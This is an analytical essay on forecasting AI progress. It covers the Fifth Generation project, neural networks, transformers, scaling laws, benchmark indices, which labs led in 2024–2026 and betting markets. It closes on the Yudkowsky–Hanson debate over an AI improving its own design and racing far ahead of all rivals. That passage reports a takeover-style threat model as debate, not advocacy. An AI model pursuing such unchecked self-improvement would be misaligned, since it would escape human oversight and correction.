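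An ordinary program is a list of instructions, whereas a logic program is a set of facts and rules from which the computer draws conclusions. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cara's, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can name Cara's grandparent without anyone having written a procedure for finding grandparents. Watkins explains in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* that the project chose Prolog, a logic language from Europe, while American AI researchers mostly used LISP, an older language.

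The planners wanted many processors to draw conclusions at once. Their target was at least 100 million logical inferences (roughly, applications of a rule) per second, about a thousand times what a typical workstation could do. When a rule leads to a dead end, Prolog goes back and tries another. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how, to work in parallel, the project moved from Prolog to languages that commit to the first rule whose opening test succeeds. Programs in KL1, the language the project settled on, were easier to spread over many processors, but KL1 lacked the automatic search through alternatives that had made Prolog attractive for AI.

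The project did build working machines. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported a complaint that a promised 1,000 parallel processors had been reduced to 64, with three years to go. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) reported that by June 1992 the machines had reached 100 million inferences per second and ran an operating system with about 133,000 lines of KL1. In *Preface*, the project's leaders, Uchida and Fuchi, also reported a complete prototype and offered the software to the world free of charge.

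Hardly anyone wanted it. Watkins reproduces a *New York Times* story from that month reporting that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry could use. Bibel put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he thought this was the wrong way to judge basic research.

One reason was that ordinary microprocessors improved every year while the project was building special ones. Tick, who had worked at the project's research centre, acknowledged in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) the criticism that the project had naively tried to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors. He thought its less visible success was training a generation of computer scientists.

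The project's bet on parallel computing was right in the long run, since today's AI chips do thousands of calculations at once. Even its bet on special-purpose chips looks better now than it did in 1992, although the chips that succeeded multiply grids of numbers and don't apply logical rules. Its bet on logic failed, and people close to the project could not see this even at the end. Bibel, who disclosed that he had shared the project's vision from the start, judged the decision to rely exclusively on logic a success in every respect. He was convinced that other computer scientists would eventually follow, but they have not done so in the more than thirty years since.

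The *New York Times* conceded that the choice had seemed wise in 1982, so it would be unfair to call it foolish. Japan patiently followed it for ten years, but that only made the mistake more expensive.

### How neural networks came back

Neural networks already existed in 1982, but few AI researchers expected much of them. Frank Rosenblatt had built an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s and made large claims for its future. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not learn some basic distinctions, and interest fell. It revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation as a way to train networks with several layers. By the end of the decade Yann LeCun had trained networks to read handwritten digits. Most researchers still preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse and often did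 as well on the small datasets of the time.

This changed in 2012 at an annual competition to identify objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network that they had trained on 1.2 million pictures using two graphics cards made for video games. Each program could make five guesses per picture. Their network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years neural networks were the dominant method in image recognition, speech recognition and translation.

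Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio deserve credit for backing the right family of methods through decades when it was unfashionable. But they did not know when it would win, and persistence alone is weak evidence of foresight. Bibel was just as persistent about logic, and people now mostly remember the persistent researchers who turned out to be right. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the image dataset used in the competition, foresaw instead that a very large dataset would matter, whichever method used it.

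*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) reports a poll of AI researchers and theorists conducted in 2012 and 2013, just as the change was happening. It asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. The results on the website of PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, show that 47.9% of the 170 respondents chose cognitive science, 39.6% chose neural networks and 21.3% chose logic-based systems.

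So neural networks were a respectable choice in 2013 but not a favourite. Over a third of respondents also chose faster hardware, and over a third chose large datasets, the two things that had just made the old networks work. The poll can't be scored properly until somebody builds human-level AI. Still, 32.5% of respondents chose methods "currently completely unknown", and the most important architecture of the next decade, the transformer, had not yet been invented.

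### The transformer's arrival

In 2017 the best language programs were recurrent networks, mostly of a kind called the LSTM (long short-term memory). They had to finish processing each word in a sentence before starting the next. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a network called the transformer, which removed the recurrence and relied on a mechanism called attention. Because a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, it makes much better use of graphics chips.

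Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had already added attention to a recurrent translation program in 2014. The surprise was that a network could work without the recurrent part. Vaswani and his colleagues showed this mainly on translation, but they also planned to try attention on images, audio and video, so they expected their design to be useful for more than text.

Few others expected so much. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, wrote *The Annotated Transformer*, a popular line-by-line guide to the design. On Stanford's CS224U podcast (2022), he recalled that it was clear at once that transformers were useful for translation. Although he understood the design in detail, he didn't think he could have foreseen how important transformers would become in the rest of machine learning.

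Forecasters failed in different ways in 2012 and 2017. The networks that won in 2012 had been available for decades, but experts had underrated them because nobody had tested them with enough data and computing power. Better experiments could have corrected that mistake, but they would not have helped anyone predict the transformer, which was not invented until 2017.

### What scaling laws predict

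For a design that already exists, researchers can now forecast a lot. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts how a larger run will perform. It predicts the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses the next token. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, in a paper about a model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

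$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word. The other terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. Researchers find $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by training many small models and fitting the curve.

If a developer always divides its compute $C$ sensibly between a larger model and more data, the formula reduces to

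$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\gamma}.$$

With the values Hoffmann and his colleagues found, $\gamma$ is about 0.15. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore removes about 30% of the loss above $E$, and multiplying it by ten again removes about 30% of what is left.

These forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had more trouble predicting particular abilities, since a smooth fall in the loss doesn't show when a model will be able to do a given task.

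Scaling laws can also be wrong, even for a single design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted scaling laws for transformers and concluded that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of data should grow equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute the error partly to using small models in the earlier experiments and not counting some of their parameters. They estimate that following the earlier advice at the scale of 2023 would have used about 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

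A scaling law can't rank designs that nobody has tested, because its constants come from measurements. In 2016 researchers could have fitted an excellent curve for LSTMs, but they couldn't have used it to predict how well the transformer, which didn't exist yet, would perform.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Choosing between new designs by training a small version of each fails when the ranking changes with size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested ten architectures at up to five sizes, over 100 models in all. One was the Evolved Transformer, a variant that an automated search found. The table compares its scores with the plain transformer's on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

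| Size | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer looked best among the small models but fell behind at larger sizes. Other designs fell behind more sharply. The Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that needs less compute, improved by only 2.7% on the pre-training measure between the base and large sizes, compared with 8.4% for the plain transformer. Overall, the plain transformer improved fastest with size, although it was not always the best at a given size.

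A forecaster who read this study in 2022 would have had good reason to back transformers, but might also have given up on mixture-of-experts models, because the largest one in the study did worse than the next size down. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to trust that result, since they had scaled the model badly. By late 2026 Alibaba's flagship model was a mixture of experts. A design may score badly because it is flawed or because nobody has learned how to train it yet, and a forecaster can't tell which from the score alone.

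Some algebra shows why rankings are so hard to extrapolate. Suppose two designs have the same $E$. In a small experiment, design B has 50% more avoidable loss than design A, but B improves faster, with $\gamma_B = 0.12$ against $\gamma_A = 0.10$. If $C$ is measured in multiples of the small experiment, B overtakes A at

$$C^* = \left(\frac{k_B}{k_A}\right)^{1/(\gamma_B-\gamma_A)} = 1.5^{50} \approx 6 \times 10^8.$$

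Suppose the researchers' estimate of the difference between the exponents is off by 0.005. The crossover could be as early as $10^7$ times the small experiment's compute or as late as $5 \times 10^{11}$ times. If that experiment took $10^{16}$ operations, B would overtake A somewhere between a run smaller than Covenant-72B and one about ten times larger than Grok 4. A company deciding what to build could choose differently depending on where in that range the crossover falls.

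The transformer's own advantage grew in this way. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 by 2023. The exact figure is very uncertain, because their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, about 80,000 times fewer than Alibaba's flagship.

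They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked most of the refinements made since 2017. The refinements helped, but by about the same factor at every size tested. This partly vindicates Hanson, who never saw a choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. Most choices don't, but occasionally one does, and its value may be hard to see in a small experiment because it grows with compute.

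Hybrids that combine attention with layers that need less compute don't seem to be another such case so far. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted scaling laws to a transformer and to a hybrid that kept a full transformer block in every fourth layer. The hybrid needed less data and compute to reach the same loss, but the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. That suggests a steady saving at every size, which would save a company money but would not leave its rivals far behind. The models had between 60 million and 760 million parameters, so a difference could still appear in much larger ones.

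### The bitter lesson as a forecast

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" predicts which class of methods will win. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off, and a more general method with far more computation overtook these programs. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

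This forecast is useful because it gives a reason to avoid both the Fifth Generation's logic programs and the expert systems in Strategic Computing, which needed people to supply the rules. It has also been accurate since 2019. Later language models learned from vast amounts of text with relatively little built-in knowledge of grammar, and developers then improved them by giving them more computation to work through each problem.

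But the essay came seven years after neural networks had won the photograph competition, so most of its examples explain what had already happened. It is also too broad to help anyone choose between architectures, because LSTMs, transformers and diffusion models all learn from data and can use more computation when they get it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people still put a lot of their own insight into neural networks. In image recognition, for instance, designers built in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

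Brooks's objection and Sutton's lesson can both be right. The transformer was a human design that was clever in how it used computation. A forecaster can learn from Sutton's lesson what kind of cleverness to look for, but not which of fifty promising papers has it.

### Why the best design may lose

The computer scientist Sara Hooker gave a different reason for caution in 2020. She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

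Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because they need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors do a few at a time. Manufacturers then developed graphics chips for video games, which need the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. A year later another group trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. Forecasting the future of neural networks in 1995 would therefore have required predicting the market for video games.

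Rush described how the lottery can perpetuate its own results. Transformers work, so chip-makers build hardware to suit them, which makes transformers work better and alternatives harder to explore. He thought this could be bad for science in the long term, though it might be the fastest way to get larger models in the short term.

The hardware lottery makes the best architecture less likely to win, but it also makes the winner easier to predict over short periods. If the winner has to run well on existing chips, there are fewer candidates, and most of the chips that will be in data centres in two years are already on order or being designed. If merit alone decided the winner, a forecaster would have to know which design was best, including designs nobody had tried.

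### The wager on attention

In 2022 Rush made a public bet with Jonathan Frankle, another machine-learning researcher. *Is attention all you need?*, on the prediction market Manifold, gives the terms. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most standard language tests on 1 January 2027, and otherwise Rush wins.

Rush had been preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and he concluded that nothing important had. Meanwhile, a state-space model called S4 was doing well on some tasks. He took the "No" side because he was optimistic that a researcher with a small budget could still find something radically new. But when the podcast's host, Christopher Potts, asked him about the bet that October, Rush expected to lose. He said that to train a very large model, a company has to plan years ahead, gather the computers and build the systems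 around them, so it is unlikely to risk a major design change even if a better design exists.

That was a real forecast, made with a stated reason more than four years before the deadline, and it looks right so far. But the leading American companies keep most of their designs secret, so whoever settles the bet may have to assume that their models are transformers because nobody has said otherwise.

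The word "Transformer-like" is harder to apply. A Manifold user asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. But Rush was unsure about diffusion models built from transformer blocks and told Potts that he would have to talk to Frankle.

Hybrid models are harder to classify. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a stricter rule, which requires attention to do more than half of the work of passing information between tokens. Jamba would fail because it consists mostly of state-space layers, though it could easily be called "Transformer-like" in ordinary speech. The rule also accepts "linear attention", a variant of standard attention that needs less computation, but rejects state-space layers, even though the two overlap mathematically. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, relies mostly on a mechanism that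 some researchers call linear attention and others call a recurrent network, so whether it counts as a transformer depends on which name is used.

### What the odds were, and how to score them

Forecasters have disagreed widely about the wager. In May 2024, will_aldred and elifland posted a question based on it on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). The group forecast that transformers would still lead was 72% in October 2024, 90% at one point in 2025, and 98% by October 2025, with 19 forecasters. It was still 98% in late November. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the chance was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

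The Brier score is a standard way to judge such forecasts. If $p$ is the probability a forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

$$(p-o)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident forecast that turns out wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if transformers still lead | Score if they don't |
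|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Manifold, 64% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squaring the error penalises overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 64% to 98% improves the score by only 0.13 if transformers still lead, but worsens it by 0.55 if they don't. The higher forecast does better on average only if the true chance is above 81%, the midpoint between the two. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

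One result won't show which site has the better forecasters. Forecasts of 64% are accurate if about 64% of those events happen, and checking that takes many questions. The two numbers also come from different months.

Some of the gap may come from uncertainty about how the bet will be resolved rather than about AI. On Manifold, one user asked about hybrids and another complained that the page for the bet lacked details. A trader who thinks transformers will lead but fears a dispute over hybrids has good reason to stop well short of 98%. Another Manifold question, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, supports this reading. It counted any recognisable transformer, however modified, and resolved close calls in favour of transformers. It stood at 97% in December 2025, though by then it had only weeks to run.

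### How far ahead can anyone see?

Forecasters can usually predict the winning architecture a year or two ahead by assuming that the current design will still lead. For language models, that prediction has been right every year since about 2018. There are solid reasons to expect it to keep working for a while, including the cost of large training runs and the chips already on order. But it takes little skill, like predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, and it fails in the years when the leading design changes, which is when a correct forecast would be most valuable. Cheap automated experiments could also shorten the period over which it works.

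The wager runs for about five years, and whether anyone can forecast the winning architecture over that period depends on how specific the forecast has to be. In 2012, after the photograph competition, someone could reasonably have predicted that neural networks would dominate language by 2017, but not that the transformer would be the design they used. If Frankle wins, he will have shown that a forecast about a family of designs can hold for nearly five years, at least while that family is doing well.

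A crude base rate gives less confidence that the transformer will keep its lead. Counting deep neural networks in 2012 and the transformer in 2017 as the only changes of leading design in the fourteen years to 2026 gives one change every seven years. If changes come at random at that rate, the chance of none in $t$ years is $e^{-t/7}$, which is 87% for one year, 49% for five and 24% for ten. But two events are a very small sample, and starting the count in a year of change overstates their frequency. Investment in transformers is also much larger than investment in LSTMs was in 2016. A chance somewhat above 49% of no change in five years therefore seems fair, and higher still if hybrids count as transformers.

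The claim is close to right for the first AGI. In February 2026, Manifold forecasters put the chance that it will be a transformer at 51%, assuming it arrives before 2049. Much of the uncertainty about the architecture is uncertainty about timing. If AGI comes within two years, it will very probably be some kind of transformer, because there is hardly time for anything else to take over. If it takes twenty years, the base rate suggests that the transformer will have been replaced, as the LSTM was. Someone with good reason to be confident about when AGI will arrive can therefore be more confident about its architecture.

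## Can anyone forecast which developer will lead?

Forecasters can usually name the few companies that will be competing to have the best model in a year or two, but nobody has shown much skill at predicting which of them will lead on a given date. Architecture doesn't help much, because the likely leaders all seem to build the same kind of model. First place on the best-known index has changed every couple of months since early 2024, although many of those changes were a company's new model replacing its own earlier one.

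### How many tests become one score

A single benchmark is a poor way to track the lead for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that models of very different ability can all score 0% on a hard test or 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that compares students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$. A third number, the slope $\alpha_b$, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The expected score is

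$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 150 and 170, and both have a slope of 0.1. One model takes only the easier test and scores 73%. Another takes only the harder test and scores 27%. Both results imply a capability of 160, so the models are level even though they never sat the same test.

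Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results, which works because enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. It only scores models with results on at least four benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses this method to make simple forecasts of future models' capabilities.

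Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others, which can alter the ranking when the leaders are close. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which put Anthropic on top for the first time since 2024. In early July, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide. A later edition had Fable 5 ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. Since the two models were the same throughout, the sensible conclusion is that they were tied.

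### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since then, with the median leader staying on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding on 8 July, so the count runs to about the end of June 2026. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest stay after GPT-4's.

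Suppose changes come at random but at a constant rate. Half of all leaders then last seven weeks, half of those last another seven, and the chance of an unbroken lead of $t$ weeks is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/7}.$$

For 26 weeks this gives about 8%, and for a full year about 0.6%.

The model is crude because it assumes the lead changes at a constant rate. GPT-4 led for a year, probably because it had few serious rivals in 2023. For the period since then, the model overstates the chance of a long lead. There were seventeen changes in about 28 months, an average of one every 7.2 weeks. If changes came at random with a median of seven weeks between them, a few long stays would raise the average to about ten weeks. Actual stays have varied less than that, perhaps because the companies release new models fairly regularly. Using the average instead of the median lowers the chance of a 26-week lead to about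 3%.

A bigger problem for forecasting the leading developer is that this count records changes in the leading model. When GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro at the top in April 2026, the count went up by one, although OpenAI kept the lead. Sorting Epoch AI's scores and release dates by company gives a very different result.

| Leading company | From | Until | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
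| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 31 March 2025 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

OpenAI had the top-scoring model for about nine-tenths of those 21 months. Its last lead in the table lasted almost exactly 26 weeks, an outcome with an 8% chance under the simple model. A forecaster who predicted every day that the current leader would also be leading three months later would have been right about 85% of the time.

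Some of these leads were very small. GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026, and their scores differ by 0.3 points. OpenAI also sells "Pro" versions that use more computation on each answer, which could have exaggerated its lead, but leaving them out changes little. Anthropic would have led by 0.1 points for one week in April 2026, and xAI's Grok 4 would have tied with o3 for a month in the summer of 2025. The more serious weakness is that these scores were estimated later, so a forecaster at the time would have seen slightly different ones.

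### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI had lost its long-held lead by the autumn. The research company Artificial Analysis publishes another index, which combines several tests. On 1 September, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first with a score of 66, the highest it had measured (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 61.

Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice within about a week. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the scores were 57 to 55 after the first revision and 53 each after the second. The revisions removed a test that the best models had nearly mastered, added new ones, and raised the share of private test material from 20% to 45%. Fable 5.1 lost its five-point lead although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis announced the tie and noted that Astra had matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost.

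Google took the lead next. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and that the model scored 59. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts it one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and adds that Google at first gave access only to people defending computer systems against attack. TecAdmin lists Carbon under 10 November, apparently when developers in general could start paying for it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65, so Carbon may have lost first place before most customers could use it.

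OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second. Anthropic was therefore first both on 1 September and in late November, but in between it had shared the lead with OpenAI and lost it to Google. The three-month rule would again have been right about who led at the end of the period, but it would have missed these changes.

Even Fable 5.2's lead depended on how much effort users set the model to put into an answer. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 is ahead only at the maximum setting. One step down, the top models are all tied at 62.

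A ranking based on votes had a different leader. Visitors to the website Arena compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜*, a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, has Carbon first in the week to 22 November with 1527 points and Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. No OpenAI model made the top ten. A gap of 24 points means that voters should prefer Carbon's answer

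$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-24/400}} \approx 53\%$$

of the time. That is a small advantage, and the margins of error nearly cover it.

| Measure, late November 2026 | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Arena votes, all questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Arena votes, building web pages | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Scientific work at a command line (companies' own figures) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

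The last row relies on two companies' assessments of their own models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 74.6% for Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Anthropic's release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claimed a score nine points above GPT-6 Astra's. Companies choose which results to publish, but they sometimes publish ones they lose. Anthropic's own figures for automating business tasks had Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

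### Google, OpenAI and ChatGPT

In 2017 a sensible forecaster would have picked Google to lead. Its researchers had just published the transformer, it designed its own AI chips, it owned DeepMind, and it had billions of users. OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory, less than two years old.

OpenAI used Google's published transformer design to build its first GPT model in 2018 and made each successor much larger. Google used transformers in its search engine and built chatbots, announcing Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021. It didn't open either to the general public at the time, partly because it worried they might give false or offensive answers. Several of the transformer's inventors left Google, including Noam Shazeer, who had worked on both chatbots and went on to co-found a chatbot company.

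OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's staff had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

Google had the better research position and the larger computers, but it had more to lose. Invented facts in its search results could damage a very profitable business, while an unknown start-up could call its chatbot an experiment. When Google hurriedly announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, an advertisement showed it making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost around $100 billion in market value in a day. A forecaster would have had to predict how much risk each company would accept, as well as judge how good its research was.

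The opposite forecast would also have failed. Many commentators dismissed Google as a contender in 2023, but it took first place on Epoch AI's index twice in 2025 and on Artificial Analysis's in October 2026.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Few people have forecast which company will lead with both a probability and a date. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board earlier in 2018, gave a probability but no date. In an email that December, which OpenAI later published, he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant next to Google and DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%". A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

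But Musk's forecast applied only if OpenAI made no dramatic change in how it worked and what it could spend. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took a billion dollars from Microsoft, so Musk can fairly say that his forecast was never tested. Forecasts about companies often have this problem, because the people in charge can hear the forecast and act on it.

"We Have No Moat", a Google engineer's memo that leaked in May 2023, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI was in a position to win, because open-source developers were overtaking both. The engineer was right that open models would stay close to the leading closed ones, but they did not take the lead. All the new flagship models on TecAdmin's November 2026 list are closed.

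Betting markets give more precise forecasts. On Polymarket, people bet real money on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August 2025. Just before OpenAI presented GPT-5 on 7 August, the price implied a roughly 75% chance that it would be OpenAI. Within hours the chance had fallen below 20%, and the market paid out on Google.

| Forecast that OpenAI would be top at the end of August 2025 | Brier score |
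|---|---|
| Polymarket before the launch, about 75% | 0.56 |
| Equal chances for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 33% | 0.11 |
| Polymarket hours after the launch, below 20% | below 0.04 |

Before the launch, traders did worse than someone who gave the three companies equal odds. One unusually dramatic month isn't enough to judge the market, but it suggests that traders knew little about a major model until they could see it, and then updated quickly.

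The outcome of the bet also depended on its rules, which used Arena's scores without the adjustment for length and formatting. GPT-5 was ahead with the adjustment, and it led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by about four points on Epoch AI's index, so someone could have judged the models correctly and still lost money by not reading the rules.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023, told Business Insider in December 2025 that his guess was that Google would win. Gemini 3 Pro had just taken first place, and OpenAI took it back about a week later, but this can't show whether Hinton was right because he gave no date or measure. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Low criticised, avoids naming a real leader by inventing a company called OpenBrain and putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Bets on who will reach AGI first can't be scored either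 until there is an agreed winner.

### Why the group is easier to predict than the leader

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. Google opened Bard to the public a week later. In 2026, Benaich described the same three companies as a three-lab race. Anyone who predicted that week in 2023 that one of the three would have the top model in November 2026 would have been right on every measure in the late-November table.

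A forecast about a group is more likely to be right because it is less specific. Suppose our forecaster had given the three companies 30% each and everyone else combined 10%. If one of the three came first, the forecast for the group would score 0.01 and the forecast for that company would score 0.49.

The group is stable mainly because so few organisations have enough compute. Outsiders can see new data centres being built and read about chip orders, so compute is one of the few parts of the race they can track in advance.

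But compute doesn't determine the order within the group. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, which was then one of the largest known stocks in the world. Meta's next big release, Llama 4, was a disappointment in 2025. In 2026, Meta's Muse Spark model scored 154.6 on Epoch AI's index, about seven points behind the leaders. Grok 4 had an enormous training run but only matched o3.

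New companies can also get near the top. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it got there in about two years. DeepSeek and Moonshot were also founded in 2023. A forecaster that year should therefore have given some probability to companies that barely existed, and a forecaster today should do the same.

### What the rankings leave out

Public rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model and three months before it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. So GPT-4 probably led in capability for longer than the year it spent at the top of the index. At the pace of 2024 to 2026, the lead would change about four times in seven months.

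Safety is a growing reason for such gaps. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only selected partners were using it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI later found that 21 notable organisations had disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The rise could have many causes, but outsiders can sometimes see the effects of a restricted model before they can test it. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Epoch AI's data includes Google DeepMind's unreleased AI co-mathematician but gives no score for it.

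A company that is more cautious about releases can look further behind than it is. For example, if Google held a model back for four months and OpenAI held one back for four weeks, OpenAI could appear to lead even if Google had trained the better model first.

The scores also miss qualities that users care about. Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being excellent at its job. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on Artificial Analysis's index, but thezvi reports that most users' reactions were negative because, although it solves very hard problems, it often misunderstands what the user wanted.

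A score sometimes reflects the work of more than one model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's safety system sent some requests to older Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output.

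## Does an early lead turn into lasting dominance?

Nobody has yet turned an early lead in AI into lasting dominance. Leading models have typically held first place for about seven weeks, and rivals have copied most of what made them good. A lead is most likely to last if the leader's AI speeds up its own research and rivals can't get comparable AI. People have argued about how likely that is since long before ChatGPT.

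### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. An e-book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collects the posts.

Yudkowsky expected a single project to get far ahead of all the others. An AI that could improve its own design would use each improvement to find the next, and might become far more capable than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away while each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, but it doubled every two minutes once the average reached 1.0006. An AI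 might pass a similar threshold after an improvement that looked ordinary.

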